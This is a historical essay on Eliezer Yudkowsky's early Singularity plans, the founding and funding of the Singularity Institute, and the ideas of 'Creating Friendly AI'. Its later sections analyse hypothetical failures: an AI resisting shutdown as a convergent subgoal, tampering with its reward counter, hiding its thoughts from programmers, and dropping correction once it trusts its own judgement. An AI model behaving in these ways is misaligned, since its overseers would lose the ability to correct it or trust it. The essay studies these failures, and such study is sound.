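On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians and Singularitarians mailing lists and a third list on transhumanism. His main reason for speed was now the danger of nanotechnology, which he thought more likely than any other technology to wipe out humanity, through war with weapons built at the scale of molecules. He saw superhuman AI as the way to prevent this, so he wanted it finished before such weapons could destroy everyone. He set 2010 as the target date but preferred 2005.

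Suppose nanotechnology would destroy humanity with probability p if no superhuman AI came first, and that an AI that did come first would reliably prevent a nanotechnology war but would itself destroy humanity with probability q. Building the AI first then lowers the risk of extinction only if q is smaller than p. If p is 30 per cent, a q of 10 per cent cuts the risk by two-thirds, while a q of 50 per cent raises it. Yudkowsky planned for the AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", so the case for building it quickly depended on the AI deciding well. Bostrom's park-bench example was a reason to doubt that it would.

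The plan was partly commercial. Volunteers would write a basic AI system and give away its source code. Programmers would use it to find mistakes and write software more cheaply, companies would adopt it to save money, and an industry would grow around it, as had happened with the free operating system Linux. A non-profit institute would pay for the first prototype, then use the industry's improvements to build a seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

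Yudkowsky wanted to win over "Internet tycoons and programmers" completely, and to reach other technology enthusiasts, from science-fiction fans to readers of *Wired*, with a milder message. He wrote that "we need rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", along with chief executives who did not object to AI and politicians who did not interfere. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would take up the Singularity as a cause and become the institute's main funders.

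In 1996 Yudkowsky addressed the announcement of his essay to everyone on Earth. He later thought the easiest and safest path depended on nobody outside the "technophilic minority" hearing about the Singularity and believing in it, though he doubted this could last. He also wanted supporters to oppose regulation of AI, or evade it if it passed, and to be ready to move the project to Australia or China.

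This is the strongest evidence of a connection to California before Yudkowsky moved there, and it supports part of the critics' case. By 2000 he was seeking technology money, wanted to influence Silicon Valley's culture, and hoped governments would not interfere. He had also designed the plan to appeal to the software industry, since companies would profit from the AI long before it became superhuman.

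It is much weaker evidence that Silicon Valley produced the argument. He wrote about the millionaires as people he hoped to recruit, and expected to begin with grants from private foundations and one or two full-time developers. His case for speed dated from 1996 and his design for a seed AI from 1998. He had also mentioned the danger of nanotechnology to the Extropians in 1996. His wish to attract rich supporters may well have shaped the business plan, but he already held the beliefs behind it.

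Much of the plan soon became outdated. After the institute's founding in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note saying a private team might build a seed AI without an industry or volunteers.

### SL4 and the gathering in Palo Alto

Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, received its first email on 6 February 2000. The name, short for "Shock Level Four", came from his scale of how startling people found ideas about the future, with superintelligence at the top. Members also discussed transhumanism and threats to humanity's survival.

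In May 2000 Yudkowsky brought out a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promoted nanotechnology. On 18 May, the day before the gathering opened in the evening, he told the Extropians in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived", and that he would take the text "to Foresight" if he could print it. He also sent a notice to Foresight's news site, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, offering the paper for review and saying he might revise it before the conference.

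The Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000) lists the meeting for 19 to 21 May in "Palo Alto in Silicon Valley", with an expected attendance of 200. Registration cost between $395 and $595. Grigg (2000), in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, wrote from Alaska that he could not afford to go and hoped that those who went, "like Eliezer", would report back. Grigg's message and Yudkowsky's own show that Yudkowsky meant to attend, but neither proves that he did.

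The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) already lists a session on the dangers of "run-away AI", led by Peter Voss, who asked whether anyone could predict or guide the goals of a machine able to rewrite them. In another session, Josh Hall planned to discuss how to make machines at least as ethical as people. Bostrom was due to help lead a session on robotics, and Hanson one on the economics of the Singularity. The programme does not list Yudkowsky as leading any session.

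Brian Atkins, who co-founded the institute with Yudkowsky two months later, did attend. In *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference* (2000), Atkins called the event great for meeting people and finding funding, but said he met "VERY FEW people actually interested in trying to accelerate the singularity". He was disappointed that Foresight seemed to care only about nanotechnology. This is one enthusiast's impression, but it suggests that Yudkowsky's programme had few supporters in 2000, even among futurists in Palo Alto.

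The Extropians began criticizing the new version before the meeting ended. On 20 May Finney questioned whether a module for code could do much without understanding what a program was for. When Dan Fabulich suggested that it could do part of the work and leave the rest to the other modules, Finney asked, "How powerful is it supposed to be?" and added that the document was "not very clear".

Version 2.2.0 of "Coding a Transhuman AI" followed on 7 September 2000. Yudkowsky (2001) recalled in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that he told the list that month he was taking a short break from the paper to write a "small subpaper called 'Friendly AI'". By the following April, the subpaper was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper.

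## The institute in Atlanta and the release of "Creating Friendly AI", 2000 to 2002

When Yudkowsky began his "small subpaper" on Friendly AI in September 2000, he already had an institute, a job title and two patrons, Brian and Sabine Atkins, whom he knew from the Extropians list.

The Atkinses had met there too. Sabine Atkins (2000) told the list in *Introducing another Atkins*, on 14 September, that she had been subscribed since the end of 1998 but mostly read without posting. She had sent her few earlier messages under her maiden name, Stoeckel. She came from Fürth in Bavaria and had moved to the United States that July, aged thirty. She signed the message as a director of the Singularity Institute.

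In the same message she greeted Samantha Atkins, a programmer and no relation, whom she remembered from "Eliezer's AI Plan to Singularity session". She did not say where the session took place, but Samantha Atkins had recently become a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, whose Senior Associates had gathered in Palo Alto in May. Yudkowsky may therefore have presented his plan at that gathering, although its programme didn't list him as leading a session.

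Yudkowsky had moved to Atlanta by 25 June. When list members wondered how the city would change him, he answered that you could teleport from a Chicago highway to an Atlanta one and not notice "until your hubcaps melted". He gave no reason for the move, but the most likely one is that the Atkinses let him live rent-free on property they owned.

### When the institute began, and what it was for

The founders set up the institute under Georgia's law on non-profit corporations. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the institute's own web page, which gave 27 July 2000 as the date of incorporation and named Yudkowsky and the two Atkinses as founders. A blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, *Yudkowsky* (2005), gives 22 July and leaves out Sabine Atkins. 27 July, a Thursday, is the better date for the incorporation, because 22 July was a Saturday, when a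 state office would normally be closed.

The website Edge's biography, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, dates the founding to 2001, which is almost certainly a mistake. The institute's tax return for 2000, which the timeline also quotes, gives its incorporation date as July 2000. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the return for 2024, also lists 2000 as the year of formation.

On the Extropians list, Natasha Vita-More asked whether the institute meant to do research on the Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He wrote that the founders had refined their analysis until they knew this course was much more promising than any other. On 3 September Brian Atkins added that John Smart of singularitywatch.com was already working on publicity, conferences and general study of the Singularity.

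In its tax filings the institute described its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A charity normally files its return for 2000 in 2001, and by then Yudkowsky had spent months writing about Friendly AI. The wording is therefore good evidence of what the institute wanted in 2001, but weaker evidence that the founders had safety in mind when they started it in July 2000.

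### Who paid

The best account of Yudkowsky's funding is *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, a message he sent after the funding had stopped. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that his fellowship had paid $24,000 a year and that the Atkinses had also given him a place to live. He guessed that a new funder would have to pay about $32,000 a year to leave him as well off, which implies that the housing was worth roughly $8,000 a year.

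Yudkowsky worked on "Creating Friendly AI" from September 2000 to the middle of June 2001, about nine and a half months. If those rates applied throughout, his patrons spent roughly $19,000 on his pay and $6,000 on his housing while he wrote it. He was already signing himself "Research Fellow" in early September 2000, so the fellowship probably covered the whole period, though the rate may have changed.

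On 8 April 2001 the institute announced that it could accept tax-deductible gifts. Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, told the Extropians that it had become a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. In a notice for the Foresight Institute's news site, Yudkowsky (2001) said his own institute was also beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects".

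The institute said on its page that it depended "solely" on individual donors. The Atkinses were not the only large ones, because Yudkowsky's 2002 message mentions a gift from "one of our previous major donors", whom he does not name. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the best-known Silicon Valley donor, came later. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists his foundation among its supporters, but according to the timeline, his significant support began with a fundraising campaign that opened in December 2005.

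This money supported very little besides Yudkowsky. On 19 April 2001, he told volunteers that work on Flare, a programming language intended for AI, could not start until the institute had "at least one full-time person to run the project". One volunteer, Adrian Tymes, had already offered to help write part of the system, and Yudkowsky had asked him to wait. The institute launched Flare that July under Dmitriy Myshkin, another programmer willing to volunteer, and cancelled it in 2003.

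### From a subpaper to a book

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a later edition, reproduces Yudkowsky's version history of the text. The sizes are those of the web files, which include formatting codes, so they overstate the amount of prose.

| Date in 2001 | Version | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | 0.2 | 187K | He put an unfinished version online without linking to it |
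| 14 February | 0.3 | 363K | He added large amounts of material |
| 21 March | 0.4 | 437K | He finished the part on self-modifying AI |
| 9 April | 0.9a | 744K | He added "vast amounts of new material" |
| 18 April | 0.9 | 748K | He released it for "open commentary" |
| 18 May | 0.9.02 | 782K | He separated it from "Coding a Transhuman AI" |
| 12 June | 0.9.05 | 909K | He added to several sections |
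| 15 June | 1.0 | 909K | The institute launched it formally |

At the start of the year, "Creating Friendly AI" was still part of "Coding a Transhuman AI". When Yudkowsky announced the open commentary version on 18 April, he called it "Friendly AI", and its sections were numbered 4.1 to 4.5. It became a separate document a month later, and the rest of the old paper became "General Intelligence and Seed AI". The final text fills 278 typeset pages, including references.

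About two-fifths of the April version went online in the nineteen days before 9 April. Yudkowsky may have drafted some of that earlier on his own computer. But readers could not have commented on most of it before the April release, because he had not told them where it was.

The release on 18 April also made the institute the owner of the text. Yudkowsky changed the copyright notice from "2000" and "Eliezer Yudkowsky" to "2001" and "Singularity Institute". He was one of the institute's three directors and its main researcher, and no evidence shows that another researcher had to approve what he published, although an institute's name on a document can suggest that colleagues have checked it.

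The announcement invited comments from "the academic and futurist communities" and stressed that this was "not the official launch". It also asked readers to read the frequently asked questions before writing in, because the institute had "already heard quite a few questions about Friendly AI". According to the preface to version 1.0, those questions came from mailing lists over the years, so arguments on the lists shaped at least that part of the book.

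It is harder to tell whether the two months of open commentary changed anything important. The text grew by 161K, or 22 per cent, between the April release and version 1.0. In the version history, the only changes Yudkowsky attributes to suggestions are "minor suggested bugfixes" on 24 April. He may have made the larger additions in response to critics, or simply to finish the book.

Some headings did become more sober. The April version had a heading that described human-style political rebellion by an AI as "just plain silly", which became "is Absurdity" in the typeset edition. "The secret actual definition of Friendliness" lost the word "secret". The typeset edition also has a glossary of more than forty pages, which the April table of contents does not list. These changes would suit readers who did not know Yudkowsky from the lists, though whoever typeset the later edition may have altered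 some of the headings.

### Press coverage and the short version

Declan McCullagh, a technology reporter, covered the April release for *Wired* in an article called "Making HAL Your Pal", after the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yudkowsky wrote to him on 19 April, and McCullagh sent part of the letter to his mailing list with permission. The next day, Leitl (2001) forwarded the excerpt to the Extropians in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*.

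Yudkowsky liked the article's title and summary but thought too much of it was about him. The first sentence described how he had "devoted his young life to an undeniably unusual pursuit". He would have preferred some detail about the proposal that might have made a reader who knew cognitive science want to learn more, such as its use of "probabilistic supergoals". This meant that the AI would treat its own most basic goals as possibly mistaken. He had no degree to cite, and wrote that his credentials depended on people "looking at my present-day work and seeing that it is good".

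That standard was fair but demanding. To judge the work, a reader had to get through several hundred pages that an unknown author had written and no journal or publisher had checked. Most people would look for some other sign that it was worth the time, and a reporter with only a few hundred words would naturally describe the author instead.

In the letter, Yudkowsky also responded to critics who were angry that the institute had published a long theory and no software. He answered that the institute said openly that it had no code and begged for the money to write some. He asked "How would people know we were worth funding" if it did nothing in the meantime. This suggests that the book was also meant to show donors what the institute could do. He also told McCullagh that he thought the government might well "interfere and mess up the Singularity", and that he was not promising success, only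 doing what gave it the best chance.

On 3 May, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's new website, KurzweilAI.net, published *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which introduced the ideas that Yudkowsky had complained the press left out. The article referred readers to the institute's site for the "book-length explanation". To explain probabilistic supergoals, it used the example of a programmer who tells an AI that the sky is blue and adds the next day that it is purple at night. The AI has to understand that it should correct its earlier belief. Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that would accept corrections to its goals in a similar way.

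The article also explained why the institute was publishing before anyone could build such an AI. It compared the problem to the Y2K bug, in which computers that stored years as two digits could not tell 2000 from 1900. Using four digits is easy when a programmer thinks of it at the start, but replacing two-digit years in finished systems was very expensive. Similarly, a research group might find it easy to include a few safety features in an early design and very hard to add them once the AI could resist changes to its goals.

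The comparison holds only if researchers keep the early design. If they build advanced AI in some other way, the features added to the early design will be wasted, however little effort they took. The institute believed that true AI was possible within ten years, a forecast the article called "confessedly unconservative". The institute knew of only one project advanced enough to begin using its advice.

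### The launch in June

Version 1.0 came out on 15 June with the "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI" (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation). The timeline dates the Guidelines one day earlier, perhaps only because the page went online the day before the announcement. McCullagh's April message already had the word "guidelines" in its heading, but he was referring to the open commentary version of the longer text.

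In the Guidelines, the institute made recommendations to AI developers, including features they might need soon so that they could add others later. "Creating Friendly AI" explained the reasoning behind these recommendations. The copied Wikipedia article compares the Guidelines to a set that the Foresight Institute had issued for nanotechnology, so Yudkowsky had a model for the Guidelines from people he knew.

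The typeset edition opens with two endorsements. Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called the book "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist and chairman of the Foresight Institute, wrote that the Singularity Institute had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

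Goertzel and Drexler both knew a great deal about related subjects, and their praise shows that the book impressed some people outside Yudkowsky's mailing lists. It does not show that either man thought the design would work, since Goertzel praised the intelligence of the writing and Drexler credited the institute with a beginning. Drexler was also a friendly reader, because Yudkowsky was a Senior Associate of his organisation and had named him in 1998 as an ally on the speed of progress. In October 2010 Goertzel published an essay titled "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

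According to the copied Wikipedia article, the response from transhumanists and futurists was "strong and positive", even among people who doubted that AI would arrive soon. The article names none of them and reads as though a supporter wrote it. It also mentions no response from academics, whose comments Yudkowsky had also requested. The two endorsers are listed with positions at a company and a futurist non-profit, not at universities.

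### The San Francisco imprint

The PDF of "Creating Friendly AI" that readers are likely to find today has San Francisco, June 15, 2001 on its front page as the place and date of publication. But the institute was then in the Atlanta area and did not move to California until 2005.

Several details show that this edition dates from more than a decade after the launch. The front page uses the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the organisation adopted in early 2013, and adds "previously known as the Singularity Institute". The reference list gives an access date of 24 November 2012 for one web page. It also includes an article by Nick Bostrom dated 2002, which Yudkowsky could not have cited as a published work in June 2001.

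The same reference list gives San Francisco as the place of publication for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", another text from the Atlanta years, so the error on the front page is unlikely to be an isolated slip. Whoever produced the new edition probably used one standard imprint for the institute's old papers without checking where the institute was when each came out. The front page also includes a ready-made citation, so anyone who copies it will repeat the mistake.

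The imprint is therefore no evidence that the book came from the Bay Area. The text itself is probably much closer to the original, because the version history ends on 15 June 2001 and the preface still describes the launch as recent. But it may have small changes, such as the email address for comments, which belongs to the institute's later website.

### Where the book came from

The evidence for "Creating Friendly AI" is much better than for the 1996 essay, and it answers most of the six questions.

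| Question | Answer | How certain is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the author live? | In or near Atlanta | Nearly certain |
| Where did he publish it? | On the Singularity Institute's website | Certain |
| Who read it? | Members of the Extropians list, people around the Foresight Institute, and some AI researchers | Certain for a few named people, otherwise likely |
| Who paid? | Brian and Sabine Atkins, perhaps with other donors | Very likely |
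| Whom did he say he was addressing? | "The academic and futurist communities", and AI developers | Certain |
| Who reviewed or edited it? | Readers who chose to send comments; no editor is known | Likely |

Among the book's readers, Foresight Institute members had the closest ties to Silicon Valley. Two months before the official launch, Yudkowsky posted a notice on the Foresight Institute's news site inviting them to discuss the open commentary version at that weekend's gathering. The gathering, which the copied Wikipedia article places in Palo Alto, also had a special interest group on the Singularity.

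Critics who say that technology money paid for these ideas are partly right here, since the Wikipedia article describes Brian Atkins as an internet entrepreneur. But his money came from Atlanta, and he shared Yudkowsky's interests before he paid him anything. The Atkinses' money gave Yudkowsky time to write. As directors, they could also have influenced the text, but there is no sign that they did. Brian Atkins had complained in May 2000 that too few people wanted to accelerate the Singularity, so it would have been surprising for him to order a book that gave so much space to safety.

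The evidence fits a different criticism better, that a small subculture shaped the argument. Yudkowsky met his patrons on the Extropians list, tested his ideas there, and announced the draft there first. He also took many of his frequently asked questions from mailing lists. Academics were welcome to read the book and comment, but the people most likely to hear of it already took the Singularity seriously.

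### The end of the Atkinses' support

In November 2002 Brian Atkins announced that he and Sabine could no longer give the institute money because of "a long series of personal financial issues". He stressed that they still believed in its work and would remain on the board. This would not hurt the institute's main fund, but Yudkowsky would have to find someone else to pay for his fellowship.

Because Yudkowsky was both a director and an employee, the institute had adopted a rule that it could pay him only from gifts that donors had set aside for the fellowship, not from the main fund. The rule, which the law did not require, protected donors from a director who might vote himself their money. But it also meant that the main fund could grow while the institute's researcher ran out of money. The Wikipedia article's claim that funding had doubled every year is therefore compatible with the crisis,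 especially as the article gives no amounts and the institute had started from nothing.

In "The Plan to Singularity", Yudkowsky had expected the first grants to come from private foundations. By 2002 he had little hope of getting money from the large ones. He thought most of them had interests too narrow for an unusual project, took many months to decide, and had committees of people "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He asked instead for introductions to small foundations where one or two founders could decide quickly, and he thought an individual donor was even more likely to provide funding. He asked people not to suggest Bill Gates or the Ford Foundation unless they had a real reason to expect a grant.

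A previous donor had given enough to continue the fellowship from November to the end of February 2003. After that, Yudkowsky planned to live on his savings while working full-time on the Singularity. If his savings ran low, he would look for a job that left him some energy for the work, an outcome he said he would "consider a failure".

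## What "Creating Friendly AI" proposed and what its author later withdrew

In 1998 Yudkowsky had expected a superhuman mind to find out what was right and act on it, but by 2001 he no longer relied on this. "Creating Friendly AI" assumed that an AI would want only what its design led it to want, which is close to the point Bostrom had made against him with the park bench example. The paper aimed for an AI that would want to benefit people, keep wanting to while rewriting its own code, and help its programmers find their mistakes.

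Yudkowsky ruled out any design that would work only while the AI was weak or misinformed. He compared the problem to building a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky applied the engineer's caution to AI by planning for a machine that went from human level to superintelligence within weeks or hours, had its own nanotechnology, and left no second chance after a serious error. He thought such a rapid rise was the most likely outcome.

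### Why an AI would not hit back

Yudkowsky thought a young AI that was punched in the nose might notice only that a fist had hit its nose, and decide not to stand there next time. If it knew a little more about people, it might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should be punching itself every so often. To invent hitting back, it would have to work out that the person meant to harm it, that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back, and that a punch now might therefore prevent others later. People inherit a reflex to hit back, which evolved because retaliation discouraged attacks on their ancestors, so their fists clench before any conscious thought.

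An AI able to edit its own code could install the same reflex to retaliate, but Yudkowsky thought it would have little reason to. Brain cells are slow, firing at most about 200 times a second, so people need ready-made responses. A processor that runs two billion steps a second can work out its response afresh each time and lose almost no time. He guessed that a reflex would save between 0.01% and 1% of the time, but it would sometimes make the AI retaliate when doing so damaged its own goals.

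Yudkowsky also traced human selfishness to evolution, which works mainly through the survival and reproduction of individuals and so produced goals centred on the self. An AI's goals would not be self-centred unless somebody made them so. Selfishness, he wrote, is "something that's added, not something that's taken away", so programmers would not have to suppress a selfish nature. A Friendly AI would look after itself only because it was useful to its goals, as a writer looks after a computer.

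People also hold beliefs that flatter them, and Yudkowsky illustrated the cause with four equally able candidates for tribal chief. One admits that she wants the privileges of the job. Another honestly promises to do as well as anyone else. A third lies about being better than the rest and risks getting caught. The fourth wins the most support because he sincerely but wrongly believes he would be far better, so he can make the biggest promises without lying. Over many generations, this favours people who honestly overrate themselves. An AI without such ancestors would have no particular tendency to overrate itself. It also wouldn't resent low status and rebel, because that resentment evolved in tribes where rank helped decide who got food and mates.

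This argument rules out some human motives, but it doesn't show that an AI would be safe. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI built only to reduce traffic congestion might run over pedestrians because it had never occurred to the AI that this was bad. He also wrote that very different goals can lead to the same subgoals, which he called "convergent". Almost any AI could do more with better software and more computing power, and would have a reason to want something with its goals to go on existing. It can therefore resist being switched off without a survival instinct. His list of convergent subgoals to avoid included turning human bodies into computing hardware.

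The argument also depends on how people build the AI. In a footnote, Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly stupid AI might copy "punch back" from human literature, though he thought it might just as easily try to strangle the attacker or burst into tears. He treated such copying as an oddity, but it is now a normal way for an AI to acquire human traits. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they can pick up human patterns of behaviour that they did not evolve and no programmer gave them.

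### Where a subgoal gets its value

"Creating Friendly AI" distinguishes supergoals, which an AI pursues for their own sake, from subgoals, which it pursues only because it predicts that they will serve a supergoal. Yudkowsky made Friendliness the only supergoal. Even self-improvement was a subgoal, worth pursuing because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good. This reversed his 1998 design, in which the AI would first become more intelligent and then look for the right goals.

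The AI values an action by going through its possible outcomes, multiplying the probability of each by how well it fulfils the supergoals, and adding up the results:

value of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Subgoals don't appear in the formula. They are shortcuts that save the AI from working everything out again, and a subgoal should lose its value as soon as the AI stops expecting it to help.

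Yudkowsky's example is an AI alone in a room during a thunderstorm. It has a camera, a microphone and a monitor that it can flash, and its goal is a loud noise. It has noticed that loud noises follow bright flashes, but it knows nothing about lightning, so it estimates an 80 per cent chance that light causes noise. If that is true, a flash should produce a noise 95 per cent of the time. A noise earns 100 points and flashing the monitor loses 1, so the first flash has an expected value of 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75 points.

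The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. To see how this should change its beliefs, imagine 100 such rooms. In 80 of them light does cause noise, but 4 of those stay silent this time. In the other 20, light does nothing. That makes 24 silent rooms, and the AI's theory is true in only 4 of them. The AI's confidence in the theory falls from 80 per cent to about 17 per cent, and the value of flashing falls with it.

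| Flashes that have failed | Chance that light causes noise | Value of flashing again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 75 points |
| 1 | 16.7% | 14.8 points |
| 2 | 1.0% | −0.1 points |

(The figures leave out his small correction for real lightning that happens to strike at the same moment.)

After two failures the AI stops, without needing anything like pain or frustration. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a system in which value spreads to whatever tends to accompany the goal. Such a system might come to value flashes and keep making them whether or not a noise followed.

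An AI has to keep some subgoals, such as curiosity, even after many failures. Yudkowsky proposed telling the AI, truthfully, that curiosity rarely succeeds but is very valuable when it does. If the AI starts out 98 per cent confident that curiosity works about once in a thousand tries, it takes 6,086 failures in a row to reduce that confidence to 10 per cent.

### The Riemann Hypothesis and the pleasure counter

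Yudkowsky named one hypothetical disaster after the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. Someone asks an AI to solve the problem, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to do so, killing everyone, including the person who wanted the answer. Yudkowsky called this kind of error a "subgoal stomp" because a means destroys the end it was supposed to serve.

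It could happen because the AI has the right supergoal but doesn't look far enough ahead. Predicting every consequence of every action would take too much computing power, so Yudkowsky suggested that the AI first run a check that needs little computation. If an action would affect a very large amount of matter, the AI should spend much longer thinking about what could go wrong.

It could also happen because the programmers make the proof itself the supergoal. The AI's reasoning is then sound, but its goals leave out the programmers' further purpose for the proof and the fact that they did not want it enough to kill six billion people. Yudkowsky's rule was that programmers should never turn one of their own subgoals into a supergoal for the AI.

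Yudkowsky thought the short-sighted version was unlikely to surprise anyone. Programmers would see many harmless errors of the same kind in the laboratory, and an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would also notice that doing so was not Friendly. But some errors may stay hidden until the AI is powerful, so a plan that assumes no second chance can't rely on harmless errors as warnings. Yudkowsky himself described this as the "Nightmare Scenario", in which an error ruins the AI's goals before it is intelligent enough to find the fault, and becomes noticeable only once the AI can conceal it from the programmers.

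"Wireheading" is named after the idea of a wire that stimulates the brain's pleasure centres. An AI with a counter that records its successes might find it easier to increase the counter than to succeed. Yudkowsky replied that an AI uses its present goals to compare possible futures. If its goal is to cure a disease, and it predicts a future in which the counter reads a billion but everybody is still ill, it will judge that future a failure and try to prevent it.

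This reasoning works for an AI whose goal is to cure the disease. But if the programmers have made the counter the goal, the AI would reason in the same way that it should increase the counter and protect it from interference. Yudkowsky (2004) warned of this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a Friendly AI should aim for. He wrote that an AI whose goal was a "reward button" might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward.

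### How an AI could find out that its goals were wrong

An AI can correct a subgoal that produces bad results, but it has no higher goal by which to correct a supergoal. Suppose programmers build an AI to carry out hospital patients' requests, then realize they forgot about delirious patients. If the AI regards its original goal as correct by definition, it will oppose the correction, because it would carry out fewer requests after the change.

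Yudkowsky thought that programmers were almost certain to make mistakes like this. He distinguished between an AI that makes the right decision, one that can learn what the right decision is, and one that wants to learn it. He thought that making an AI want to learn was the only one of these problems specific to Friendly AI. An AI that wanted to learn could recover from its programmers' mistakes.

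Yudkowsky's basic mechanism, "external reference semantics", was meant to stop an AI from defending a mistaken goal. The AI would treat its supergoal as a hypothesis about Friendliness that could be wrong, as a map can be wrong about a city. It would therefore welcome the programmers' corrections as better information about what it had been trying to do all along.

The AI then treats what programmers tell it as evidence. Yudkowsky called such statements "programmer affirmations" and gave an example of how much one could change the AI's confidence. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. If the idea is true, there is a 90 per cent chance that the programmers will say so. If it is false, the chance that they will mistakenly say it is true is only one in 10,000. Out of 100,000 cases, the AI would hear the statement in 9,000 where it is true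 and 9 where it is false. Hearing it therefore raises the AI's confidence from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

The result depends mostly on how rarely the programmers are wrong. If they made the statement by mistake once in a hundred times, there would be 900 false cases alongside the 9,000 true ones, and the AI's confidence would reach only 91 per cent. This is one reason Yudkowsky insisted that programmers be honest. If they call things 99 per cent certain and one in five turns out to be false, the AI will learn to read "99%" as "80%". Affirmations were meant to guide an AI too young to see why a behaviour mattered, without turning that behaviour into a supergoal. With experience, the AI could check the affirmations for itself.

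Answers to moral questions are much harder to check. An AI can count discoveries, but no instrument can measure whether it ought to obey a delirious patient. If the AI treats a programmer's opinion as evidence about Friendliness, it needs some idea of what Friendliness is apart from that opinion.

"Shaper/anchor semantics" was an attempt to supply this idea. Shapers are the principles and other influences that produce people's moral judgements, such as the belief that everybody counts equally. Suppose a programmer holds that belief but keeps favouring patients from her home town. An AI that copied her answers would copy the favouritism, but one that looked for their causes could keep the belief, which she endorses, and discard the favouritism, which would embarrass her. Anchors were meant to help the AI find and absorb moral ideas that the programmers did not know they used. Together, shapers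 and anchors were meant to stop the AI from mistaking its programmers' errors and omissions for morality.

"Causal validity semantics" extended this to the AI's own design. The AI would examine how each part of itself came to exist, and whether that was a good reason to keep it. A line of code is normally evidence that a programmer thought it was a good idea, but a typing mistake or a bit flipped by radiation isn't, so the AI should repair the damage even if it has altered the AI's goals. Yudkowsky said that writing source code "is not thought control". If a programmer can't persuade the AI to crave ice cream by typing a message to it, writing the craving into the code won't work for long either. The mechanism was meant to catch errors in the architecture, including errors in the idea of shapers and anchors.

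But the AI has to use its existing goals and reasoning to judge which causes are good, so if those are faulty, it may approve its own faults. Yudkowsky acknowledged that "some causal circularity in goal systems may be irreducible". He hoped that an AI with a sound core could correct any number of surface errors, but he didn't show how to write that core or how to test whether an AI had one. The worked probabilities show how an AI could learn from evidence, but not that it would learn the right morality.

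The AI's willingness to accept correction may also be temporary. It defers to its programmers because it thinks they know more about Friendliness. Once it believes it knows more than they do, by the same reasoning it should follow its own judgement. Yudkowsky wanted this to happen eventually, since his ideal AI would do the right thing even if every programmer was wrong. But if the AI's judgement is slightly off, the programmers will lose their influence when they most need it.

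### Rules for an AI that may be mistaken

Yudkowsky used the word "injunction" for a rule that is worth following even though it looks pointless on most occasions. Always leaving for the airport half an hour early, for example, usually wastes time but occasionally prevents a missed flight. He wanted a young AI to follow some injunctions even when it saw no need for them, to protect it from dangers it could not yet foresee.

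An "ethical injunction" has no exceptions, because an AI that decides to break it is more likely to be wrong than right. His main example was that a young AI must never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Suppose that of every hundred young AIs that decide they ought to hide something, ninety-five have developed bad goals and five have found a serious mistake by their programmers. An AI that knows these figures should distrust its argument for hiding something, even if it can't find a flaw in it.

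An AI that has already gone wrong may ignore the injunction, so Yudkowsky proposed that the AI help build safeguards while its goals were still good. For example, it could copy its thoughts to storage it could not alter, so that the record would reveal any plan to deceive before the AI could carry it out.

A person might resent this sort of monitoring, but Yudkowsky argued that an AI with no special attachment to itself could judge its own reliability as it would judge that of any other new and untested machine. It would then agree with the programmers that it needed watching. He called this agreement "unity of will". He rejected fixed rules like Asimov's laws because an AI that can rewrite itself would eventually remove a rule it had no reason to keep. He wanted safeguards that the AI would restore if somebody deleted them.

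Even an unselfish AI could resist safeguards, however. If it is certain that its goals are right, it has a reason to stop anyone from interfering with them. The plan therefore works only while the AI remains unsure that its goals are right.

Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI could stop obeying an ethical injunction once it was considerably more intelligent than people. He trusted the AI to judge this because it would not have the human habit of self-flattery, but it could still overestimate its intelligence for other reasons.

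### Politics, and Hibbard's critique

Yudkowsky ended with policy. He opposed both regulating AI and "relinquishment", which meant giving up the technology, and favoured "selective support" for projects that took Friendliness seriously. He argued that AI was the one powerful new technology that could have a conscience, and that a Friendly AI could help people deal with the others. He also expected that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with building an AI at all.

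One of his own arguments counts against this. With enough computing power, a team may be able to build an AI without understanding intelligence very well, but computing power can't replace an understanding of Friendliness. Better hardware therefore helps careless teams more than careful ones. Supporting the careful teams might help them finish first, but it doesn't stop the others.

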